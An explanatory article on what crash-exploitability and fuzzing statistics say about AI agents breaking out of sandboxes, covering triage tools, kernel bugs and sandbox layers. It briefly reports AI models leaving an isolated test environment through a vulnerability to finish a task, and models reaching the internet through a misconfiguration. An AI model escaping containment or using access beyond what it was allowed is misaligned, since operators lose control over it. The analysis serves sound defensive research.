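# What crash exploitability statistics say about AI agents breaking containment by accident

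## Crashes, control and containment

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, writes and executes programs, and uses the results to choose its next step. Operators often confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that should limit what the code inside it can reach. Software enforces those limits, and much of it is written in languages such as C and C++, whose programs can contain memory-safety bugs. These bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Triggering one usually just crashes the program, meaning that it stops because of an error. Occasionally, whoever triggered the bug instead gains control over what the program does next, and may even be able to make it run their own code.

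Security researchers have published many counts of how often crashes lead to control. These counts are relevant to how likely a containment failure is when an agent probes its surroundings with no plan to leave them and something breaks. In a containment failure, the agent reaches systems or data that its sandbox was meant to block. The likelihood depends heavily on what is counted and on what "accident" means.

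### A write that goes nowhere

*The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, compares a memory-safety bug to a request for item 11 from a list of ten. Unless the programmer or the programming language blocks the request, the program may return something from a different list. Depending on the bug, an attacker might read private data, corrupt data, or run malicious code. The guide cites a finding that about 70 percent of Microsoft's published vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 were memory-safety bugs. The share can be much lower in newer code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20 percent in Android in 2025. But old code stays in use, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) still describes these flaws as a serious risk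 to critical infrastructure.

Using a wrong address usually crashes the program because most addresses have no memory behind them. The operating system gives each program a map of the memory it may use, and on a modern machine that map covers a tiny part of the possible addresses. Suppose a variable should hold the address of a customer record but still holds zero, and the program tries to write the number 7 there. No memory is mapped at address zero, so the processor blocks the write and alerts the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the separation between programs. The kernel then stops the program, and the user sees an error message.

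*Analyze Crashes to Find Security Vulnerabilities in Your Apps*, a guide for Windows developers by Abouchaev, Hasse and colleagues, gives a write to address zero as an example of a failed write that an attacker probably cannot use. It treats most other failed writes as potentially exploitable and advises developers to assume the worst about every crash and fix it. This is sensible advice because fixing a crash often takes less work than proving it harmless, but the assumption is a poor estimate of how often crashes are exploitable. Automatic severity ratings rely on similar outward signs, so they need to be read with the same care.

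Crash statistics can also mislead in the other direction, because they leave out bugs that don't cause a crash. If a stray write lands on memory that the program owns, nothing stops it, and the program carries on with wrong data. Abouchaev and colleagues mention a Windows graphics flaw where the surrounding software caught nearly every error and kept running.

### The steps between a crash and control

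*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far AI models get in exploiting known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Lee and Brumley write that "exploitation is not a binary event," and they divide it into sixteen separately checked results, grouped in five levels. At the first level, the model's input only reaches the flawed code. At the second, it causes a visible failure, such as a crash. At the third, the model has partial influence over memory, but only inside a region that V8 walls off to contain such influence. At the fourth, that influence extends to all of the running program's memory. At the fifth, the model gains control.

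The middle levels matter because much work stops there. A write primitive is the ability to write chosen data to memory, which falls short of full control. An exploit is an input or program that reliably turns the bug into control. A person or model can have a write primitive for days without ever producing an exploit. A test that records only "crash" or "no crash" gives the same result for a write to address zero and a nearly finished exploit.

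Even the top level means control of only one program, and what that control allows depends on the defences around the program. Full control of V8 is roughly control of one browser tab, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic. Further defences protect the rest of the computer.

### Why exploitability is not a property of the bug alone

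The question of whether a bug "is exploitable" is incomplete. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, explains precisely why.

Dullien starts with the program the developer had in mind, and treats it as an abstract machine with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The real program imitates this machine on an ordinary processor. Normally every state of the processor either matches a state of the intended machine or lies on the way from one to another. A bug can push the processor into a state that matches nothing the developer intended, which Dullien calls a weird state. The program then keeps applying its usual rules to each new input, but on data those rules do not fit. What results is in effect a new computer, which nobody designed and which takes its instructions from the inputs.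 Researchers have called this a weird machine since a talk in 2009, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*

On this account, exploitation means choosing a suitable starting state, entering a weird state from it, and then supplying inputs that make the weird machine violate a security property of the intended program. The exploit is a program for the weird machine, which is an accidental computer, and a crash occurs when that computer halts before doing anything useful.

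Dullien's worked example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, each a 32-bit number, and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. The security property is that nobody can do better than guessing. For an attacker who sends *n* messages,

P(attacker obtains the secret) ≤ *n* / 2³².

Dullien then gives the attacker the very generous power to pause the server at any moment, flip any single bit of its memory outside a few protected cells, and let it resume. If the server keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each entry also stores the location of the next, one flipped bit is enough to obtain the secret. The same power barely helps against a server that keeps them in a plain array. Dullien proves that an attacker without it can reproduce anything the bit-flipper achieves against the array by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, which by the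 formula above raise the chance of obtaining the secret by only about two in a million.

Two programs with the same specification and the same fault give opposite results only because the programmer arranged the data differently. In the linked-list version, the attacker learns the secret without taking control of anything, while the server executes only its own instructions in a permitted order. A containment failure can consist of reaching data, so a statistic that counts only control will miss some events that an operator would care about.

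By Dullien's own assessment, the reassuring half of the example does not extend very far. Given enough preparation time, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule", and the paper lists cases where much of the security community dismissed a bug as harmless before somebody exploited it. For large programs, "not exploitable" often means that nobody has managed to exploit the bug yet. But the condition about preparation time matters just as much, because an agent that stumbles on a bug has done no preparation.

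*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) criticises the scope of *Weird machines* and widens the definition of an exploit to cover unintended behaviour in which the program never enters a weird state. Such behaviour need not corrupt memory or cause a crash, so crash statistics can provide little information about it.

In real software, too, whether a bug can be turned into control depends on the target. Vander Stoep describes a memory-safety bug in an Android image library that Google's engineers caught before release. Android's default memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, places forbidden zones around large blocks, so the faulty write would have hit one and caused a crash where it might otherwise have corrupted memory silently. This kind of defence, which makes a bug harder to turn into control without removing it, is called a mitigation. Google calls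 the flaw non-exploitable under that allocator, but not every Android manufacturer uses it, so the flaw may still be dangerous on some phones.

Some mitigations stay effective much longer than others. Dullien prefers those that detect corruption and stop the program, whatever the attacker was attempting. If a defence blocks one technique, an attacker may have to do extra work only once, because they can then reuse the replacement technique against the same target.

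The attacker's skill matters just as much. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same 41 bugs and the same limit of 300 turns. In the main version of the test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then unreleased, used 18 of the bugs to run its own code, while the eight publicly available models did so with none. A conversion rate (the share of triggered bugs, or of attempts, that end in control) therefore depends on the bug, the target, the mitigations and the attacker, and it goes out of date as attackers improve.

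### Which software holds an agent in

A typical agent sandbox has several layers. The innermost is the process, which has its own memory and can be restricted to certain files and system functions. The process often runs inside a container, a group of processes with a private view of files, users and network connections. Containers use few computing resources, but they all rely on the host computer's kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them.

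Some operators add another layer here. The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* (2026) uses gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's requests before they reach the real kernel. Others give the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code must then get past the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the simulation, to reach the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts agent sandboxes by whether the boundary lies at a shared kernel, at a separate kernel, or inside a language runtime that checks what programs do as they run.

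The network needs its own defences. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary that protects the host from the one that protects everything else the agent might contact, and a sandbox can be strong at one and weak at the other. Agents often need to download packages or call outside services, so operators route this traffic through proxies and other shared network services, with rules about what may pass. Even an excellent virtual machine doesn't fix a badly configured proxy. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing works only "if all relevant effects are mediated".

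All of these designs let the agent run code inside the sandbox, because a coding agent needs to do so. Prasakis explicitly assumes that the agent has full privileges there. This changes what most crash statistics mean for containment. Suppose an agent compiles an image converter, feeds it a broken file, and gains control of the converter. The agent could already run code in the sandbox with the same permissions, so it is no closer to escaping.

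If the same converter runs outside the sandbox, as a shared service that accepts the agent's files, the same bug becomes a possible way out. The bugs that matter for containment are in boundary components, meaning software whose failure could let code out of the sandbox: the kernel where containers share it, the virtual machine monitor, or a network service outside the sandbox. Much of the published evidence comes from ordinary libraries and applications, which are not boundary components when they run inside a sandbox.

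Which components are on that list depends on the sandbox's layout. If an agent gains control of the kernel inside its own virtual machine, the virtual machine monitor still separates it from the host. But a network filter running inside that same virtual machine can no longer be trusted. *Airlock* (2026) assumes that the agent may take over its whole virtual machine, so it moves the network and storage rules into a separate one.

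Many agents run without a sandbox, for example directly on someone's laptop, and so have no containment to escape. In an informal survey by Prasakis, with 68 respondents who used coding agents, fewer than 40 percent ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from personal and university networks, so the exact share means little.

### Three things people call an accident

In an unaimed containment failure, the agent retries a broken command or sends malformed data to a service, and the input happens to open a way out. Dullien's theory allows for this because it represents the attacker as a probability distribution over machines that produce inputs, and a distribution need not have a goal. But control requires someone to decide what the program does next, so a lucky first input is not enough. Either the inputs that follow must also happen to steer the weird machine somewhere useful,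 or the agent must notice its new position and begin to steer on purpose.

A task-driven containment failure is an accident only from the operator's point of view. The agent deliberately finds and uses a flaw in a boundary that blocks its assignment. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026 when they left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The relevant figures for such failures are those for capable attackers making directed attempts, which can be many times higher than those for blind input.

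Sometimes an agent crosses a boundary that was already open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, although their instructions said they had no access. This kind of failure requires no memory-safety bug, so even a very low rate of turning crashes into exploits doesn't make it less likely.

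### One data set, several rates

Even when the kind of accident is settled, the same evidence can yield very different percentages. In an invented example, a team tests a program by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Two billion inputs produce 5,000 crash files, each a saved input that crashed the program. Crash triage, which sorts crashes by underlying bug and likely severity, traces the files to 40 distinct bugs. Specialists then make ten attempts to exploit each bug. Six of the 400 attempts gain control. Those six exploit only two of the bugs, which together account for 25 of the crash files.

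| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash files that trace to a bug somebody exploited | 25 of 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Distinct bugs that somebody exploited | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Specialist attempts that ended in control | 6 of 400 | 1.5% |
| Generated inputs known to have gained control unaided | 0 of 2 billion | 0% |

All four rates are correct. The rate per crash file is the least stable, because it depends on how often the fuzzer hit each bug. If one of the two exploited bugs had been the most frequent in the program, with 2,000 crash files, the rate would have risen from 0.5 percent to at least 40 percent, even though both bugs would have been just as hard to exploit.

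The share of bugs a model exploits rises with more attempts, because a bug counts if any attempt succeeds. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues report 21 of 41 because they include results from a second version of the test, which gave the model extra prompts. The success rate per attempt is lower but is a better measure of how likely a single try is to succeed. Anthropic comes close to measuring this rate in a separate test that runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs.

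The numerator also depends on what counts as a success. On ExploitGym, a test with 898 known vulnerabilities, Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes (17 percent) for Mythos Preview if only exploits of the assigned bug count, and 226 (25 percent) if any route to running unauthorised code counts. The lower figure is better for measuring skill with a particular bug, but an operator worried about containment would want the higher one, because it doesn't matter to the operator which bug let the agent out.

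The zero in the invented table seems to be the best guide to accidental failures, but it is also the easiest figure to read too much into. Fuzzers save the inputs that make a program fail visibly. An input that gained control and left the program running might never have produced a crash file, in which case nobody would have examined it.

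## What crash-triage tools measure

Fuzzers usually save more crash files than people can examine. Krohn-Hansen (2012), in *Program Crash Analysis*, writes that a run of a million test cases can typically produce thousands of crashes, and that Firefox users can send Mozilla as many as 2.5 million crash reports per day. Developers therefore use software to do the first sorting. A claim that some share of crashes is "exploitable" often relies on these triage tools, so its value as evidence depends on how they classify crashes.

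### How !exploitable rates a crash

Microsoft released !exploitable, one of the first triage tools to rate crashes, in 2009 as an extension to its Windows debugger. The tool grew out of the fuzzing of Windows Vista, which took 14 months and more than 350 million iterations, according to Microsoft's *The History of the !exploitable Crash Analyzer*. Announcing the release, Shirk, a member of the team behind it, said the tool groups similar crashes and rates each crash "Exploitable", "Probably Exploitable", "Probably Not Exploitable" or "Unknown".

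The tool groups crashes by call stack, the chain of functions that were running when the program stopped. It condenses the chain into a short code and treats crashes with the same code as one issue. In Microsoft's example, four fuzzers tested one parser for two weeks and found 57 crashes, with very little overlap between fuzzers. The tool grouped these crashes into 15 issues, and two of the fuzzers together had found 13 of them.

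This method assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) found no direct test of that assumption and gives a reason to doubt it: a stray write can damage memory in one place and crash the program much later, in unrelated code. Tools differ in how much of the call stack they compare. Some use only the last function, others the last three or five, and some the whole chain, so the same crash files can yield different numbers of "bugs" and therefore different conversion rates per bug.

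Grouping also leaves in crashes that aren't the tested program's fault. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that fuzzes software libraries. Its automated triage cut 1,098 crash reports to 128 candidate bugs, of which human reviewers confirmed 102. In 12 of the 26 false alarms, the agent had failed to find the library's rules for correct use. The reviewers checked only whether each bug was real, and a real bug may still be useless to an attacker.

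To rate a crash, !exploitable reads the instruction at which the program failed. *Automatically Assessing Crashes from Heap Overflows*, by He, Cai and colleagues, explains that it also reads the other instructions in the same unbroken run of code. The tool then applies fixed rules. A crash on an illegal instruction gets the top rating, on the assumption that an attacker diverted the program, while a division by zero gets a low one.

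A single crash rarely shows how much of the data an attacker could have chosen, so the rules treat all of it as chosen by the attacker. When a program crashes while copying memory, for example, an attacker might control the source, the destination, the amount copied, or some combination of these. The tool treats all three as under the attacker's control. Microsoft acknowledges that this is probably not the case, but accepts the false alarms because it considers the underlying coding error so serious. It says a high rating marks only "the sort of crash that experience tells us is likely to be exploitable". The rating also does not account for mitigations, which may be enough to prevent an exploit.

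The assumption suits fuzzing because the malformed data reaches the program by the route an attacker would use. For other crashes, Microsoft says the rating holds only if an attacker controlled the data behind the failing instruction. That condition also matters for sandboxed agents. If an agent crashes a shared service with a malformed request, it chose at least some of the data involved. But if the host's kernel crashes during an ordinary build job, the faulty data may have had nothing to do with the agent.

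### From crash labels to vulnerability records

Similar rule-based tools followed, including Apple's CrashWrangler and a plugin from the security centre CERT for GDB, a debugger widely used on Linux. Google's AddressSanitizer instead adds checks to a program when developers build it. These checks catch many faulty memory accesses as they happen and report the type of error, such as the use of memory that the program had already released. Developers learn more about the bug this way, but they can't tell from the type of error alone whether anyone could exploit it.

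Google's ClusterFuzz, which runs fuzzing across many machines, nevertheless uses these error types to assign severity, for example by rating a use of released memory as high severity. ClusterFuzz also runs the fuzzing for OSS-Fuzz, a service that covered 1,320 open-source projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). The OSS-Fuzz issue tracker sorts reports into "Bugs" and "Vulnerabilities", according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). Security bugs go automatically into a public vulnerability database, so a bug can have a vulnerability record even though nobody has tried to exploit it.

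### Ratings checked against known bugs

In 2018, the fuzzing survey reported that nobody had systematically evaluated whether these rule-based tools' ratings were correct. Park, Kim and Son (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning*, tested two existing tools on bugs already classified as security bugs or ordinary bugs. They collected and validated 339 bugs from the JavaScript engines of Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's browsers. Of these, 174 were ordinary bugs and 165 were security bugs, most of which had an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities or had earned their finder a reward. The team then rebuilt old versions of the engines and reproduced 766 crashes, up to four per bug because an engine can be built in several ways.

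The GDB plugin did badly. Leaving out the 53 crashes it rated "unknown", its accuracy was 51 percent, about what a coin toss would achieve. Its precision, the share of flagged crashes that really came from security bugs, was 48 percent. It flagged nearly all the security crashes it judged, but also 85 percent of the crashes from ordinary bugs. The counts behind these figures show what each rating was worth:

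| Rating by the GDB plugin | Crashes | Of these, from security bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 466 | 269 | 58% |
| Probably exploitable | 180 | 40 | 22% |
| Probably not exploitable | 67 | 15 | 22% |
| Unknown | 53 | 44 | 83% |
| All crashes | 766 | 368 | 48% |

The plugin's top rating gave a little information about whether a crash came from a security bug. Crashes rated "probably exploitable" were as likely to come from one as crashes rated "probably not exploitable", and crashes the plugin could not classify were the most likely of all.

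AddressSanitizer looked better, with 76 percent precision, but it missed 40 percent of the security crashes it classified. Both figures come from only 68 crashes. Its reports on another 378 crashes were too generic to classify them, and 190 of those crashes came from security bugs. Park and colleagues concluded that neither tool was fit for sorting bugs in JavaScript engines.

Their own tool, CRScope, is a machine-learning classifier trained on vendors' past decisions. It reached 88 percent accuracy and 89 percent precision on the three engines combined when trained on older crashes and tested on newer ones. But the team measured that precision on a sample they had balanced between security and ordinary crashes. If only one crash in twenty came from a security bug, the same error rates would give a precision of about 30 percent. CRScope also relies heavily on the names of functions inside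 each engine, so it would need new labelled bugs before it could rate crashes in a kernel or a virtual machine monitor.

The mix of crashes in a dataset can make a tool look better than it is, as an earlier classifier shows. *Exniffer* (Tripathi, Grieco and Rawat, 2018) trained a classifier on crash dumps, which are snapshots of a program's memory at the moment it stops, and reported "high accuracy". Park and colleagues point out that only 166 of its 523 crashes were exploitable. A program that always answered "not exploitable" would have been right 68 percent of the time. The crashes came from two research collections, VDiscovery and LAVA, according to *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022), and LAVA's bugs are artificial. Park and colleagues retrained a version of Exniffer on their browser crashes, without its few hardware-based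 measurements. Its accuracy was 77 percent overall and ranged from 69 to 86 percent between engines.

These browser tests count a bug as a "security bug" if the vendor treated it as one. Vendors often do this without seeing an exploit, so even a tool with perfect precision would not show how many of the crashes it flags could lead to control.

### When language models do the rating

Developers now also ask language models how serious a bug is. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage it allows. Scores run from 0 to 10 and fall into levels from Low to Critical. A flaw can be severe without involving memory, so these ratings are even less like a conversion rate than !exploitable's ratings are. They still show similar errors.

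Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to rate the severity of 240 real bug reports for which the vendor and the finder had agreed on a score. With prompting alone, the best result was 49.6 percent of reports rated correctly. Answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.2 percent. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

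All eight models are old, so the accuracy figures may be out of date, but the explanation is likely to hold for longer. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires some confidence that no such route exists, and bug reports rarely provide that. Feng and colleagues found that models assumed the worst case when information was missing, much as the rules of !exploitable do. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the same in a small follow-up. Given a report about a missing password check, it inferred an account takeover that the finder had never claimed and scored the flaw 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 after another copy of the model rewrote the report to separate claims from evidence. The two published scores for that flaw were 8.1 and 3.5, so the standard for judging the model was also uncertain.

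Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Echo, a software supply-chain company, compared the model's severity ratings for 27 findings that had CVE entries with those of outside assessors and the software's maintainers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that 14 of the model's ratings were wrong, 13 too high and one too low.

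| Severity | Rated by Mythos Preview | After outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Most of the errors were small, since the totals in the table are possible only if nearly all the overrated findings were one level too high. The largest miss was a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows. Mythos Preview rated it Critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low, because an attacker would need to have a privileged internal credential already. Conditions like that depend on how people deploy the software, so source code alone seldom shows them.

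With only 27 findings, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The sample also wasn't random, because Anthropic (2026) prioritizes critical and high-severity findings when reporting to maintainers, and a finding first rated Critical can only be downgraded. But on Anthropic's public dashboard of 2 November 2026, Claude and the outside firm agreed on the nine most recent findings with visible ratings, rating them all "high".

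Larger counts also suggest that the model rates severity too high, though less often. Akto's *Your Mythos Security Toolkit*, a vendor page that repeats Anthropic's numbers, lists 6,202 high or critical findings in open-source projects. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* projects nearly 3,900 if the rates seen in human review hold. If both figures describe the same findings, the projection implies that reviewers would keep about 63 percent of the high or critical ratings.

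Mythos Preview and other Claude models are much better at recognising that a flaw is real. By that November date, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of their findings and confirmed 94.2 percent. But the confirmed findings include flaws in code that attackers can't normally reach, so 94.2 percent is not the share that are exploitable.

Models can also underrate a bug's severity. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on bug reports from Eclipse, a programming tool. After extra training for the task, Llama 3 missed 64 percent of the critical reports and Qwen 2.5 missed 31 percent, mostly by rating them one level too low. These were ordinary software bugs, so the percentages don't carry over to security, but they show that a model's rating can't safely be treated as an upper limit on a bug's severity.

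### What a share of "exploitable" ratings is worth

In the browser tests, the GDB plugin flagged 84 percent of crashes from security bugs and 85 percent of crashes from ordinary ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the plugin would label about 85 percent of a team's crashes "exploitable" whether all of them or none of them came from security bugs. The team could therefore learn almost nothing about its bugs from that share, which mostly reflects the tool's rules. Other tools may separate the two groups better, but a reader can't tell how much better unless somebody has checked them on similar software.

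High exploitability ratings still help developers decide which crashes to look at first. But if most highly rated crashes never lead to a containment break, an operator who used the share of crashes rated high as the conversion rate would greatly overstate the risk.

The share isn't a reliable upper limit either, because some dangerous bugs get low ratings or none. In tests by He and colleagues, !exploitable rated four of the nine programs "unknown", although all nine had the same general kind of memory-safety bug. The researchers' own tool, which followed the programs past the point of damage, rated one of the four highly exploitable, two unlikely to be exploitable, and one in between. People also underrate bugs. Park and colleagues mention two Chrome bugs that reporters had filed as ordinary ones. Establishing that they were security bugs took five months in one case and ten in the other.

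A crash-triage tool rates only the crash it is given, but the same bug may do something worse with a different input or a moment later. Abouchaev and colleagues describe programs that crashed while reading memory, which looks less serious than crashing during a write. If those programs had continued, the same bad data would have caused a dangerous write. Researchers have found the same problem in kernel bugs that first looked low-risk. A low rating is also harder to confirm than a high one, which a working exploit can prove right.

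## What fuzzing records show

Severity ratings are predictions, and large fuzzing programmes have now run long enough for researchers to compare some of them with what happened later. The best-known programme for ordinary software is OSS-Fuzz, which Google announced in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

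If the 50,000 bugs include the vulnerabilities, then vulnerabilities make up 26 percent of them, almost the same share as in 2017. OSS-Fuzz labels bugs as vulnerabilities largely by type of error, so many of them may not be exploitable. The share also depends on which projects take part. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found low vulnerability ratios in Rust and Python projects, although the vulnerabilities there tended to be more critical.

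### The faults behind the reports

The most detailed breakdown, *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021), is several years old. It covers 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, dated May 2016 to October 2020, and groups the most common faults by the main harm each causes.

| Main effect | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops, stalls or exhausts its resources | 12,316 | 52% |
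| The program's logic goes wrong, for example in arithmetic | 5,613 | 23% |
| The program reads memory it should not, or uses unset values | 3,232 | 14% |
| The program writes outside a block of memory | 438 | 2% |
| Other faults | 2,308 | 10% |

More than a quarter of the reports concerned programs that took too long or ran out of memory. These failures can take a service offline, but they are not memory-safety bugs. Including them in the denominator makes any conversion rate lower than it would be for memory-safety bugs alone.

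Writes outside a block of memory are the most direct threat in the table, since they can let an attacker run code. Their share is 2 percent, but the share of dangerous bugs could be higher, because faults in other rows can have worse effects later. For example, Ding and Le Goues describe an arithmetic error that produces a wrong position in memory, which the program then uses.

Ding and Le Goues also searched the public CVE catalogue for entries that cited an OSS-Fuzz report. Only 98 of the 23,907 bugs (0.4 percent) had one, and 46 of those involved dangerous writes. A CVE entry doesn't require an exploit, and somebody has to take the trouble to file it, so this percentage doesn't measure how often bugs become exploits. Of the 438 bugs that wrote outside a block of memory, 40 had an entry, and nothing suggests that the other 398 were harmless. Ding and Le Goues think that developers without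 a security background may not know why CVE entries matter, or may not want to go through the process. Their study is good evidence of how programs fail under fuzzing, but it doesn't count exploits.

### How many bugs cause the crashes

OSS-Fuzz removes duplicates before it files a report. A fuzzer's raw output is much larger because the fuzzer keeps hitting the same bugs by different routes. In *Igor*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on ten programs, where about 254,000 crash files came from only 39 bugs. They matched each crash to its bug by applying the developers' fixes one at a time and noting which files stopped crashing the program. This took about 30 working days.

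The tool Igor starts from a crash file and looks for an input that still triggers the crash while running as little of the program as possible. This strips out behaviour unrelated to the bug. Igor then groups crashes that took similar paths through the program. It produced 48 groups for the 39 bugs, while the other methods gave counts at least ten times too high.

Much of that tenfold gap comes from one program, xmllint, a tool for checking XML files. In the sample that Jiang and colleagues used for the comparison, it crashed with 901 different call stacks but had only eight bugs. The other nine programs together had about 145 call stacks for 31 bugs, or just under five per bug. A conversion rate based on "unique" crashes will therefore be too low, by an amount that varies greatly between programs.

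Readers of published fuzzing results often cannot check for this. *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on fuzzers that try to reach a chosen bug. Only five gave enough detail for others to repeat the step that matched crashes to bugs. In the team's own experiments, a small change in that step could substantially alter a fuzzer's measured performance. *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)*, a 2024 thesis by Hazimeh, one of Igor's developers, also criticises the use of crash counts to compare fuzzers.

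Duplicates are also common in Linux kernel crash records, which matter more for containment because containers share the host's kernel. Google's syzbot has fuzzed Linux continuously since 2017. *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined every syzbot bug that developers had fixed by November 2020. Syzbot had sorted 3,243,946 crash reports under 2,526 titles. The researchers linked titles that the same fix had closed, then checked the causes, which reduced the 2,526 titles to 1,686 bugs.

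Syzbot's own sorting overstated the number of bugs by about half, a much smaller error than in Igor's test programs. But each bug produced about 1,900 crash reports on average, so a conversion rate per crash report would mean little.

### Kernel bugs that looked minor

Syzbot stops a test at the first error it detects. This makes sense for finding bugs, because the kernel is already corrupted and later errors rarely help developers find the cause. As a result, however, a report may describe only the mildest effect of a bug.

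*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) re-examined 1,170 syzbot bugs whose reports suggested a low risk, looking for worse effects. It let tests continue past the first error, varied the original trigger, and analysed kernel paths that the trigger had not taken. Each bug got at most eight hours of processor time. It found at least one high-risk effect in 183 of the bugs, or 16 percent. Of these, 173 offered a write primitive and 42 could influence which code the kernel ran next, with some doing both.

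Of the 287 bugs whose original report described a faulty read of memory, 137 (48 percent) had a high-risk effect, compared with 46 of the 883 (5 percent) whose report contained only a warning or a general fault. A developer who dismissed every faulty read as minor would have been wrong about nearly half of them. *GREBE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) similarly warns that researchers who judge a kernel bug by its reported error may underestimate it.

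The 183 high-risk bugs don't seem to depend much on any single search method. For bugs that developers had already fixed, the team also ran the search without the stage that varied the trigger, and lost only two of 131 high-risk bugs. "High-risk" means only that a bug has the kind of effect exploits usually need, and the team doesn't claim that all 183 are exploitable. Zou and colleagues investigated a few of the most promising bugs and wrote three programs that gained control over what the kernel executed. They don't say how many bugs they tried, so the success rate is unknown.

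### From the development kernel to the systems people run

Syzbot mostly tests the upstream kernel, the version in which Linux developers make their changes, with the most commonly used features turned on. Most Linux users run a distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora, which packages an older or modified kernel with different settings. Syzbot also runs its tests as root, the administrator account. Sandboxed code normally lacks root powers over its host, so it may be unable to trigger many of the bugs syzbot finds.

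For *SyzBridge* (2024), Zou, Hao and colleagues tested whether 230 syzbot bugs from the upstream kernel could be triggered on Linux distributions. They used 43 releases of Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and Suse, and ran each bug's trigger program on the releases it might affect. On average, the programs reproduced 19.1 percent of the bugs on a distribution when run as root, and 0.9 percent when run from an ordinary account. Of the 183 SyzScope bugs that had seemed high-risk upstream, 39 could be triggered on at least one of the four distributions, and only two could be triggered from an ordinary account.

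These low figures are poor evidence of safety. Five of the 230 bugs had proven exploits, according to public results from kCTF, the forerunner of Google's kernelCTF programme, which rewards researchers for working kernel exploits. The original trigger programs set off none of these five from an ordinary account, so anyone using those programs to judge exploitability would have wrongly ruled out all five.

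The programs often failed because the distribution had a different configuration, even though it contained the bug. The team's tool, SyzBridge, adapts a trigger program to each system, and this raised the number of bugs an ordinary user could trigger by 1,300 percent. The adapted programs still failed in many cases. Zou and colleagues checked 40 of these failures by hand and found that in 36 of them the distribution didn't have the bug.

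They then applied the tool to a larger set of 282 high-risk upstream bugs. An ordinary user could trigger 53 of them on at least one distribution, and the team considered these likely to be exploitable. The number per distribution ranged from nine on Suse to 50 on Fedora, so an operator's choice of host system makes a considerable difference. The team then picked five of the 53 that had no publicly known exploit and wrote one for each.

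| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Syzbot bugs with a publicly known exploit on a distribution | 5 of about 5,000 | 0.1% |
| High-risk bugs with such an exploit | 5 of 282 | 1.8% |
| High-risk bugs that an ordinary user could probably exploit | 53 of 282 | 19% |
| Bugs in that last group that the team set out to exploit, and did | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Counting only high-risk bugs raises the rate about eighteenfold. Searching for exploitable bugs, rather than waiting for someone to publish an exploit, raises it roughly another tenfold. The bottom row needs more caution because only one of the five exploits worked against an up-to-date Ubuntu system with all its defences on. For the other four bugs, which developers had already fixed, the team turned off several defences and wrote simplified exploits, without testing whether full versions would have worked. Even if the team picked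 the five bugs at random, a sample this small is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 55 percent.

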